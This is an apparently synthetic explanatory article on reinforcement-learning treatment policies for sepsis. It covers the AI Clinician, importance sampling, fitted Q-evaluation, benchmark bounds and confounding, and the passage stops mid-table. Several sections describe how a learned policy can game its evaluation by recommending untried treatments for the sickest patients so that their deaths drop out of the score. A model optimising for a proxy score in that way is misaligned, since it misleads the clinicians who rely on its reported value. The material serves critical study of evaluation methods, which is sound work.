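# What scrutiny of reinforcement-learned treatment policies found: sepsis dosing and the oversight of AI agents

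## How reinforcement learning was applied to sepsis dosing

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the immune response to an infection damages the body's organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Since about 2017, researchers have used reinforcement learning (RL) to train software on old patient records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. RL is a method for learning which action to take in each situation to maximise total reward over time.

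The best-known of these systems is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) estimated that its choices had a higher average value than those of the patients' doctors. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of how clinicians respond to the system, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) described the 2018 paper as highly influential in critical care, but wrote that it had drawn criticism because the system's recommendations often depart from what clinicians at the bedside understand to be right.

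### Sepsis and the dispute over fluids

Sepsis affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States, according to Sivaraman and colleagues. Blood pressure falls for several reasons at once, as *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) explains. The lining of the blood vessels produces too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the muscle in the vessel walls. Small vessels leak fluid into the surrounding tissue, and in some patients the heart muscle weakens. About 70% of the blood is in the veins, and when they relax, less of it returns to the heart to be pumped out.

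Clinicians monitor septic patients' mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and their lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They diagnose septic shock when a patient who has had adequate fluid still needs vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 mmHg or more and has a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. About 40% of these patients die.

Fluid refills the circulation, so more blood returns to the heart and each beat pumps more. A vasopressor such as norepinephrine tightens the arteries and squeezes the veins, which pushes blood back towards the heart without adding fluid. Both treatments have drawbacks. The benefit of a rapid infusion of fluid often fades within an hour, and the excess collects in the lungs and other tissues, so oxygen has further to travel from the blood to the cells. Patients on vasopressors usually need a bed in intensive care,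 and doctors watch for organs losing their blood supply.

Clinicians have long disputed how much fluid to give first and when to add a vasopressor. McMullan and Silversides describe a trial in more than 3,000 severely ill children with fever, in which 7.3% of those who received no rapid infusion died within 48 hours, compared with about 10.5% of those who did. Observational studies in adults also link fluid accumulation with death, but McMullan and Silversides caution that such studies cannot show whether the fluid did harm or sicker patients simply accumulated more of it. The records used to train the software have the same ambiguity.

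The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international treatment guidelines, suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.4 litres for a person of 80 kg), and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It suggests adding vasopressors if low blood pressure persists, based on evidence of very low certainty. If circulation is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg, its panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid.

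Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested the choice directly in ARISE FLUIDS, a randomised trial of 1,000 adults with early septic shock. One group received vasopressors at once and little further fluid, while the other received more fluid first and vasopressors later if needed. Median fluid volumes over the first day were 1,140 mL and 2,248 mL respectively. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), but clinicians knew which treatment each patient had received, which may have biased their reporting. Peter Jones, who led the trial in New Zealand, concluded in MRINZ's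 *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient.

An average result like this cannot show whether some patients do better with more fluid and others with earlier vasopressors. RL researchers had begun studying that question years before the trial's results were published.

### One patient as a sequence of decisions

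Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, describe intensive care in the vocabulary of RL: a patient's condition calls for a treatment, the treatment helps to bring about a new condition, and the new condition calls for another decision. Consider an imaginary patient of 68 with pneumonia and sepsis, whose first 12 hours look like this:

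| Hours | State (a few of the measurements) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | MAP 58 mmHg, lactate 3.4 mmol/L, heart rate 118 | 700 mL of fluid, no vasopressor |
| 4–8 | MAP 61 mmHg, lactate 3.1 mmol/L, heart rate 112 | 150 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| 8–12 | MAP 69 mmHg, lactate 2.2 mmol/L, heart rate 98 | 40 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min |

Each row is a time step. The state is the summary of the patient at that step, and the action is the treatment given in it. The move from one row to the next is a transition. Transitions are uncertain, so another patient with the same measurements and the same 700 mL might have got worse. The reward is the score that the learner maximises. If it depends only on survival, the reward is zero for every row here, and a single reward comes at the end, when it is known whether the patient survived.

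A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol with more detail about the individual patient. The doctors in the table also followed a policy, though nobody wrote it down. RL researchers use the term "behaviour policy" for the treatment pattern of the clinicians who produced the records.

The hard part is working out which treatments helped. If a patient survives, the cause could be the early fluid, the norepinephrine in the second step, or neither. RL methods address this by giving each state a value, which is the total reward expected from that state onward under a given policy. An action is good if it tends to lead to high-value states, even if it earns no immediate reward.

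RL programs normally find these values by trial and error. A program that plays the board game Go can lose any number of practice games without harming anyone. Doing the same in a hospital would mean giving patients random doses and counting the deaths, which Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call "patently unethical" in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Researchers therefore turned to offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of past records without trying actions out. The records show only what happened after the doses that doctors chose, not what would have happened after other doses.

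The approach spread quickly. Liu and colleagues found 21 studies of RL in critical care from 2010 to late 2019. Of these, 16 concerned drug dosing, and 17 appeared in the last three years of that period.

### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues began with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital, which covers 61,532 admissions between 2001 and 2012. They kept 17,083 admissions of adults who met the current international definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure on which sicker patients score higher. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. In those cases, doctors stop a dying patient's vasopressors because further care is futile, and a program given only doses and outcomes could learn false lessons from the pattern.

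The researchers took up to 72 hours of data for each patient, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divided the record into 4-hour windows. Within each window, they averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and summed quantities such as urine output. They later called the 4-hour step "quite coarse" and described it as a trade-off between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes. Critics have treated it as a separate source of error.

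Each 4-hour window of a patient's data held 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and earlier illnesses. No two windows were alike, so the authors grouped similar ones into 750 clusters using k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points around a chosen number of centres. Each cluster became a numbered state, and two further states stood for discharge and death. More clusters would have described patients more finely but left too few examples in each.

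**Actions.** The authors divided the total fluid in each window into five levels. The first was zero, and the other four were equal-sized groups of the non-zero amounts. They divided the highest vasopressor dose the same way, after converting the various drugs to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. Combining the fluid and vasopressor levels gives 25 possible actions. The top fluid level was above 530 mL in four hours, and the top vasopressor level was above 0.45 µg/kg/min. The 700 mL in the first row of the table above would count as the highest fluid level with no vasopressor.

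The learner received a reward of +100 if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. Nothing else, including blood pressure, affected the reward. Jeter and colleagues objected that a learner with no reward for adequate blood pressure has little chance to learn what vasopressors are for. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the choice, arguing that treatments which improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival in trials.

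**Transitions.** For each state and action, the researchers then counted how often patients in the training data had moved to each of the other states, and turned the counts into probabilities. These form a table of 750 by 750 by 25 entries. In an example from Jeter and colleagues, a patient in state 517 receives action 8, and the table gives the probability of each possible next state.

The table is large relative to its training data. The training set was a random 80% of the admissions, or 13,666 patients, with an average of about 14 windows each. These roughly 200,000 windows had to cover 18,750 pairs of state and action, an average of about ten per pair, and doctors used some treatments more often than others. The researchers therefore excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the program to treatments that doctors had used with some frequency in each state.

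In their 2019 reply, they reported that under this restriction the recommended action was one doctors had taken more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They offered this as evidence that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never make. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had taken the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

They also used the table to simulate 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a fair check that the table reproduces average outcomes under the treatments patients received, but it cannot confirm the table's predictions for a policy that treats them differently.

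**Policy iteration.** With the table in place, finding the best policy is a calculation. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, T is the probability of reaching it, R is the reward on arrival, V is the value of being there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The authors set γ at 0.99, so a late death weighed nearly as much as an early one.

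In an invented example, a low dose of vasopressor in state 517 leads to a state worth 60 in 80% of cases and to one worth −40 in the other 20%. The value of giving the dose is 0.99 × (48 − 8), or 39.6. If giving no drug leads to the same two states with chances of 60% and 40%, the value of that option is 0.99 × (36 − 16), or 19.8, so the program selects the vasopressor. Policy iteration starts from a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until no switch brings an improvement. The final policy is optimal for the table, but whether it is good for patients depends on how well the table describes them.

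The clusters depend on which patients are in the training set and where the clustering algorithm starts, so the researchers built 500 models, each from a different random selection of admissions. They scored each model on the remaining 20% of admissions using off-policy evaluation (OPE), which estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under another policy. They kept the model with the highest lower confidence bound. The top score among 500 models tends to overestimate how well that model would do, which is one reason to test it on other data.

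The second database was the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), a collection run by the company Philips with more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 intensive care units across the United States. The authors dropped 331 of the units because their records of fluids or vasopressors were too sparse, and after other exclusions they had 79,073 admissions with sepsis. Survival at 90 days was not available, so they used death in hospital as the outcome. Jeter and colleagues questioned whether such a heavily filtered cohort could validate anything. The authors replied that patchy records are normal in real hospitals and that they had set their exclusion rules in advance.

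### The headline results

On the eRI patients, the authors estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to +100. They concluded that the system's choices were "on average reliably higher" in value than human clinicians'.

The two numbers are easier to judge when converted to death rates. Because of the discount, a survivor with a full 72 hours of data contributes about 84 points rather than 100. In eRI, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which gives a score of about 57, almost exactly the clinicians' figure. By the same arithmetic, a score of 84.5 would mean almost no deaths. No known change in fluids and vasopressors has an effect close to that size, which is a reason to examine the estimation method before attributing the result to the doses.

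The second claim rested on a simpler comparison between the dose each eRI patient had received and the dose the system would have recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed and rose as the dose given went further above or below the recommendation. Vasopressor doses came very close to the recommendation 58% of the time and fluid doses 36% of the time. The comparison is loose because, as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in their reply, it averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

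On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the AI policy. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four. The researchers saw this as some support for starting low-dose vasopressors early, which others had already proposed as a way to avoid excess fluid.

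ARISE FLUIDS later compared a similar shift towards vasopressors with more liberal use of fluid and found no gain in survival. This makes it unlikely that the AI Clinician's general shift towards vasopressors could save many lives. The trial is not conclusive evidence against the software, because it covered only the first day of septic shock and gave everyone in a group the same broad strategy, whereas the AI Clinician adjusts doses to the patient and also covers milder sepsis. But any large reduction in deaths would have to come from matching doses to individuals, which is the part of the policy that is hardest to check from records.

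An earlier system from an overlapping group of researchers had instead prescribed vasopressors sparingly, much as the doctors had. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III and the same grid of 25 actions. Instead of 750 clusters, they used a neural network that took in the measurements directly, and they added small rewards at each step for falling SOFA scores and falling lactate. They warned that the policy might be unsuitable for the sickest patients, for whom they had little data, and that their estimates of its value might not be reliable. The two systems learned from largely the same records, so much of the difference between their policies must come from the researchers' choices of states, rewards and algorithms.

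### What the authors claimed

The 2018 paper concluded cautiously that the system "could improve patient outcomes", that doctors would always need to make their own judgments, and that the work would clearly require prospective evaluation in clinical trials. It added that even a small percentage reduction in sepsis mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. The public heard mainly the hopeful part. Imperial College London titled its announcement *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* and reported that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients.

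In a February 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation method favoured the AI policy, that the system could withhold treatment from patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and that claims repeated in the press could lead to harm. Komorowski and colleagues replied the following month that the critics had rebuilt the system with a different model and a fraction of the patients, and had mistaken basic research for a finished medical product.

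In their reply, the AI Clinician's developers called it a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They wrote that they aimed to show how RL could use routine hospital data where doctors disagree about best practice, and to narrow the range of treatments to a more rational set. They intended it to advise clinicians and did not claim that it would improve outcomes in every hospital. In response to the criticism that it would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, they said that doctors themselves do not know when best to start the drugs, and conceded that this first model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions".

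## Estimating a policy's results from past patients

Komorowski and colleagues obtained the AI Clinician's score of 84.5 by importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the new policy. The mathematics is sound, but very few patients in sepsis records match, and the matching patients tend to have had short stays.

### Importance sampling

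Suppose doctors made one decision per patient, whether to give a vasopressor, for 100 patients in the same state. They gave it to 20 patients, of whom 15 survived, and withheld it from 80, of whom 72 survived. A new policy would give the drug to 60 patients in 100. To estimate its results, an evaluator gives each treated patient a weight of 3 (60/20) and each untreated patient a weight of 0.5 (40/80). The estimated survival is (3 × 15 + 0.5 × 72) / 100, or 81%, compared with the 87% who actually survived.

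With a sequence of decisions, the probability of a patient's whole history is a long product. It contains the probability that the policy chose each action and the probability that the patient responded to each action as they did. The patient's responses have the same probabilities whoever chooses the doses. They therefore cancel when the evaluator divides the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy. What remains is the patient's weight:

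w = Π π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_doctors(a_t | s_t)

The product runs over the patient's time steps, and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The new policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all N patients, where R is a patient's total reward.

Because of this cancellation, the estimate doesn't require a model of how patients respond to drugs. It is correct on average over many datasets if doctors sometimes choose each action the new policy would choose, and if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. If the 20 treated patients in the example were sicker in some way that the records omit, the 81% figure is wrong.

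The AI Clinician's policy is deterministic, so it recommends one action in each state. The top of each fraction is 1 if the doctor gave the recommended dose and 0 if not. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a patient whose doctors followed the policy 12 times out of 13 contributes nothing to the estimate.

Suppose doctors chose the recommended action half the time. A patient with 13 time steps would have a 0.5^13, or 1 in 8,192, chance of matching the policy throughout. Among 3,855 such patients, the expected number of matches is 0.47, so most datasets of that size would contain no match and give an estimate of zero. If one patient matched, survived and earned a reward of 100, their weight of 8,192 would bring the estimate to about 213, although the maximum reward is 100. These errors average out over many datasets, but a researcher has only one. By contrast, one in eight patients with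 a three-step stay would match, so short stays dominate the matching sample.

Weighted importance sampling reduces the instability by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ w R / Σ w

The weighted estimate is an average of rewards that real patients earned, so it cannot fall outside the possible range. But it is biased when few patients' treatment matched the policy. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

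Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version and changed the AI policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This gives every patient a weight above zero, but the weight can still be very small. If the 24 other actions share the 1% equally, each time clinicians departed from the recommendation cuts a patient's weight by a factor of more than 2,000, other things being equal.

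### How few patients count

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues measured the problem on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Their co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states, used the same kind of 25-action grid, and split their 19,275 patients at random 50 times. Each time they learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855.

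On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 time steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps across the data. Gottesman and colleagues then evaluated the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' practice, which takes their most common action in every state. The treatment of only 167 patients matched it, and their stays averaged 6 steps.

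They called the number of patients with non-zero weight the effective sample size. Many other researchers calculate it as (Σw)² / Σw², which also falls when a few patients have much larger weights than the rest. That formula would give an effective sample size of at most 25.

A larger database helps less than one might expect. In the AI Clinician's second database, eRI, doctors' fluid doses came very close to the recommendation 36% of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, only about 0.1 of 79,073 patients with 13-step stays would be expected to match at every step on fluids alone. The real number is probably higher because agreement clusters in certain patients, but their treatment was likely simple and stable.

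The spread of the AI Clinician's score also suggests that it depended on a few patients. The developers resampled the eRI patients 2,000 times, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. At their discount factor of 0.99, one survivor scores 84.3 after 18 time steps and 87.8 after 14, so the estimates are about what they would be if survivors carried nearly all the weight. It is more plausible that those survivors belonged to a small, unusually fortunate group than that the policy prevents almost every death. Resampling cannot expose this problem because it keeps drawing on the same few patients.

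Gottesman and colleagues recommended that researchers always examine the distribution of the weights. They also suggested staying close to what doctors already do, and evaluating policies that offer several doses with different probabilities, since more patients then match. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a 2019 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. This matters for the AI Clinician, because its reported gain was far too large to be a refinement.

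Some later studies report effective sample sizes, but these are still low. *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned sepsis policies with effective sample sizes from 80 to 1,266, against 37,915 for the doctors' policy. Its best policy had an effective sample size of 860 and an estimated mortality of 11.87%, compared with 21.36% under the doctors. Four of the seven policies scored worse than the doctors on weighted importance sampling but had lower estimated mortality, so at least one of the two measures must be misleading for those four. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also found, in more than 17,000 evaluation runs, that results depended on the choice of metric.

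### A score too high for any survival rate

An alternative to reweighting patients is to build a model of how they respond, such as the AI Clinician's transition table, and calculate the policy's value inside it. Gottesman and colleagues did this too, and the model valued their learned policy at about 70. They gave a formula for judging such a number. If survival earns +100 and death −100 at the end of the stay, then

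V ≈ γ^T × (100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m),

where m is the mortality rate, T the average number of time steps and γ the discount factor, which they set at 0.95. With 13 steps, 0.95^13 is about 0.51. The mortality of 21% in their data gives a value of about 30, which agrees with their estimate for the doctors.

If every patient survived, the formula would give 51. Variation in length of stay raises this maximum slightly, but it remains below 60 when stays average 13 steps and last at most 20. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall from 13 steps to about 7. The model had therefore predicted a better outcome than every patient surviving with the usual length of stay.

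Optimising a policy against an imperfect model commonly makes its estimated results too optimistic. When doctors have rarely used a treatment in a given patient state, its estimated effect is based on few patients and may be much too high or too low by chance. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimated value in each state will tend to pick overestimates. Calculating the policy's value in the same model then counts those errors as benefits.

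Doubly robust estimators combine both methods by starting from a model's prediction and correcting it with the outcomes of patients whose treatment matched the policy. In principle the result is right if either the model or the estimate of the doctors' behaviour is right. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, the learned policy scored higher on a weighted doubly robust estimator than the doctors, a random policy and a policy of never treating anyone. But so few patients matched the policy that the result kept much of the model's upward bias. With a weighted estimator that used no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared to be the best of the four.

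### Why "never treat" beat the doctors

A policy of no treatment matches only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors at any step. Doctors leave these patients untreated because the patients are in little danger. Most survive, and the estimator counts their survival as a result of the policy.

The AI Clinician paper contained the same anomaly. It also scored a policy of giving no drugs, and Jeter and colleagues noticed that this policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. They took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation was faulty, since it implied that septic patients do better on average when nobody intervenes. They added that nearly two-thirds of the patients in each database had never received a vasopressor.

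Komorowski and colleagues accepted the explanation but denied that it applied to their policy. They wrote that the estimate for the no-drug policy "only evaluates the healthiest patients" and that this was "obviously not the case" for the AI policy. They observed that the doctors' policy resembles the no-drug policy more than the AI policy does, yet has the lowest score of the three. This comparison does not support their argument, because every patient's treatment matches the doctors' policy by definition. The doctors' score therefore includes every patient, however many or few drugs the doctors give.

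They also argued that if the bias towards untreated patients were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This argument is stronger, but it assumes that a policy can favour healthy patients only by withholding treatment. A policy could instead agree with doctors when patients are stable and recommend an unusually high vasopressor dose when they are in danger. The stable patients would then keep their weight in the estimate, while most of the dangerously ill would lose theirs. The policy's score would rise even though it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do.

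The same could have happened with the AI Clinician, because in nearly a third of its states doctors had seldom taken the recommended action. Few patients who passed through those states would match its recommendations throughout. The policy that Gottesman and colleagues' 25 patients matched was also learned, and those patients' short stays show that selection can occur without a rule of never treating. Two months before their reply to Jeter, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal had warned in the 2019 guidelines, which they co-wrote, that using only the matching decisions leaves "a small effective sample size and a biased cohort".

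Komorowski and colleagues were right that a misleading score for the no-drug policy does not prove the AI policy's score wrong, but their defence, based on average doses, cannot show that the AI policy's score is accurate. Listing the patients who carried most of the weight in the estimate, with their severity of illness and length of stay, would test it much better.

### Training and selecting for a high score

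Jeter and colleagues made the stronger accusation that the software could learn to "game the system" by acting differently from clinicians in difficult cases. Importance sampling would then leave out the patients who died under the doctors' care, while the doctors' own score would still include them.

The AI Clinician's developers derived each policy from the transition table by policy iteration and calculated the importance-sampling score only afterwards, so nothing in the training rewarded disagreement with doctors over the sickest patients.

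Other algorithms do train directly on such a score, and this can favor a bad policy. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example in which half the cases are easy and half are hard. In an easy case, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. In a hard case, half the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy earns 1 in the easy cases and −1 in the hard ones, an average of 0. But if the records are sparse, in each hard case the algorithm can choose an action that nobody tried in that case. The hard cases then have zero weight in the estimate, and the policy's estimated value is 1. Its true value may be well below 0, because some of the untried actions earn −5.

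The same distortion could have affected the choice of the AI Clinician's policy. Its developers used weighted importance sampling to choose among 500 candidate policies. Chance differences in how patients were clustered would have made some candidates disagree with doctors over very sick patients more often than other candidates did. Those policies would have scored higher, so choosing the highest score would have favoured them.

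Selecting the policy on held-out patients does not solve this. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill cite the AI Clinician's split into training and selection sets as an example of a safeguard that is generally insufficient. If a policy scores well because it avoids the treatments that very sick patients receive, it will score well on new patients for much the same reason. Testing the chosen policy in eRI guards against a high score that arose by chance in the Boston sample, but doctors elsewhere also treat their sickest patients most intensively, so the bias can carry over.

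Komorowski and colleagues tested how far their result depended on the estimate of doctors' behaviour. They fixed the AI policy and tried 500 versions of the doctors' policy, each from a different clustering. The lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4% of the versions. In the remaining third, the claim of a reliable advantage would have failed solely because of a technical choice, the clustering.

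Learned policies sometimes disagree with doctors about the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues saw that the algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended something doctors had hardly tried. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, explained why an obviously bad policy of this kind would score very well. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so the evaluation would give those patients weights near zero, and most of the deaths would barely count. They moved their own off-policy estimates to a supplement and did not claim that their policy would improve outcomes.

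Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill proposed limiting the learner to actions that doctors took with similar patients, so that it cannot avoid a bad outcome in the data by recommending a treatment that similar patients did not receive. In a simulator and on sepsis records, this produced policies with higher estimated rewards and adequate effective sample sizes. This restriction reduces the incentive to avoid hard cases, but the estimates still depend on the state containing every relevant cause.

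### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

The AI Clinician's second line of evidence, which used no importance weights, was that patients whose doses matched its recommendations had low mortality. Mortality forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. This curve looks like direct evidence that following the recommendations saves lives.

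Gottesman and colleagues drew the same curves for their own learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never gave any treatment. All three policies produced the pattern, and their curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy shows why. It always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is the dose the patient received. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, so mortality rises with the gap and the curve reflects how ill the patients were.

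The learned policy resembles the no-treatment policy on these plots because of how the researchers grouped the doses. The four non-zero levels contain equal numbers of doses, but most doses are small and a few are very large. In the AI Clinician's grid, the three lower non-zero fluid levels end at 50, 180 and 530 mL per four hours, while the plot extends to 1,200 mL in each direction. A recommendation from one of these levels is close to zero on that scale, so the gap between the recommended and received doses is roughly the dose received, as it is for the no-treatment policy. Only recommendations at the top level are far from zero. Those probably concern very sick patients, which would help explain why mortality also rises among patients who received much less than the policy advised.

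Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the curves don't adjust for patients' earlier illnesses or for how quickly they received antibiotics. They also noted that patients in MIMIC-III who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality, while the same shortfall appeared to make no difference in eRI. If the curves measured the effect of departing from good advice, such a large effect should not disappear in other hospitals.

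### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the need for matching patients by training a model to predict the total reward that a policy would earn. The model starts with a rough guess of the value of each action in each state. For every recorded step, the program then calculates a target,

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward at that step, s′ is the state the patient moved to, and π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take there. The program refits the model to these targets and repeats the process until the predictions settle. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients' first states.

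All patients contribute, whatever their doctors did, so the result varies much less from sample to sample than an importance-sampling estimate. The weakness is in the last term of the target. Suppose a patient moves into a state of severe shock in which doctors always gave a vasopressor, and the new policy recommends none. No record shows what would happen next, so the model has to extrapolate, perhaps from stable patients who went without vasopressors and did well. If it predicts +70 when the true value is −20, that error enters the target for the previous step, and then the one before that, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks it by only 1% per step.

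An evaluator who uses importance sampling can at least tell from a low effective sample size that there is little evidence. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) returns a stable number even when the records contain nothing relevant to the policy. If researchers also trained the policy with a similar model on similar data, both models may overvalue the same rare doses. FQE cannot correct for causes missing from the records, and it can fail when researchers put treatments and measurements in the wrong order within a time bin.

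Researchers still rely on these methods. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a policy that combines a language model with learned estimates of each treatment's value. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the policy's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than that of the doctors' policy (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE gave a consistent result. The policy assigns a probability to each dose, so it suffers less from the matching problem than the AI Clinician did. But the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it appears, because doubly robust estimators usually start with a value model much like the one in FQE, and an error in that model can raise both estimates.

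A standard estimator can sometimes give similar results for very different policies. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always and never giving intravenous fluids to MIMIC-III sepsis patients, using records in which some treatments are hidden. The outcome is based on SOFA scores, so lower values are better. The standard estimator gave 66.29 for always giving fluids and 67.15 for never giving them, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. A new estimator that allows for hidden treatments gave 62.10 and 68.63, with intervals far apart. Both used data from the same patients, so the apparent certainty came from a different assumption about what the records leave out.

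### Reporting a range for rarely used treatments

If records contain little or nothing about a treatment, any single estimate for a policy that uses it depends partly on a guess. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much the guess matters. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a simulated patient population by much the same method as the AI Clinician. It has 713 patient states and 25 actions, or 17,825 state-action pairs. Doctors had used the action more than 20 times in only 2,238 of those pairs, so the benchmark's outcomes for the other 87% are assumptions.

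By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rare action works as well as the average of the common actions in the same state. Under this rule, a policy that chooses doses at random saves 78.0% of simulated patients, almost the same as the doctors' 78.2%. The software also offers a harsher rule, under which any rare action leads to death. The random policy then saves 0.8% of patients and the doctors save 41.6%. The doctors' figure falls so far because nearly half of the simulated patients receive at least one rare action.

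Alif and colleagues proved that the harsh rule gives a lower limit on a policy's value, whatever the rare treatments really do. The default rule gives an upper limit if the rare treatments are no better than the common ones they stand in for. Researchers unwilling to assume this have to use a higher upper limit. One policy is certain to beat another within the benchmark only when its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit.

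The team ran 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets and compared the policies in pairs. When at least one policy in a pair might use a rare treatment, only 6.6% of comparisons were certain without the assumption. With the assumption, 46.3% were certain, but that share fell to 24.9% if rare treatments had even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit. In a separate set of 19 policies, none was certain to beat the doctors without the assumption. The best policy limited to common treatments saved 87.5% of patients, while the doctors' policy could save as many as 89.2% if their rare choices were good.

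They recommend that researchers publish the full range for each policy, the probability that it uses a rare treatment, and how much hidden benefit would overturn each comparison. Readers could then see when a ranking depends on an invented number. Many results in this field would have been presented differently, because papers have usually reported a single value with a narrow confidence interval.

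Calculating a range of this kind still requires assuming that the common treatments' effects are known. Alif and colleagues tested this assumption in a sepsis simulator, where they knew the true answer. All 152,237 certified comparisons were correct when they used the true effects of common treatments, but 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong when they estimated those effects from simulated records, as researchers must with real patients. Statistically rigorous limits on the estimation error covered at least 94% of the possible values, even with 10,000 hospital episodes, and left no comparison certain. In another test, they left diabetes, or both diabetes and blood glucose, out of the description of the patient's state, and between 9.8% and 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, depending on what they left out.

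## What patient records leave out: confounding

When Alif and colleagues removed diabetes from the description of their simulated patients, they created a hidden confounder. A confounder is anything that affects both the treatment a patient receives and the outcome. Adding records helps with a small effective sample size, but it doesn't reduce confounding. If sicker people receive more treatment and the records understate how sick they were, an estimate from a million records will be as biased as one from a thousand, with a narrower confidence interval.

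### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill, and its doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
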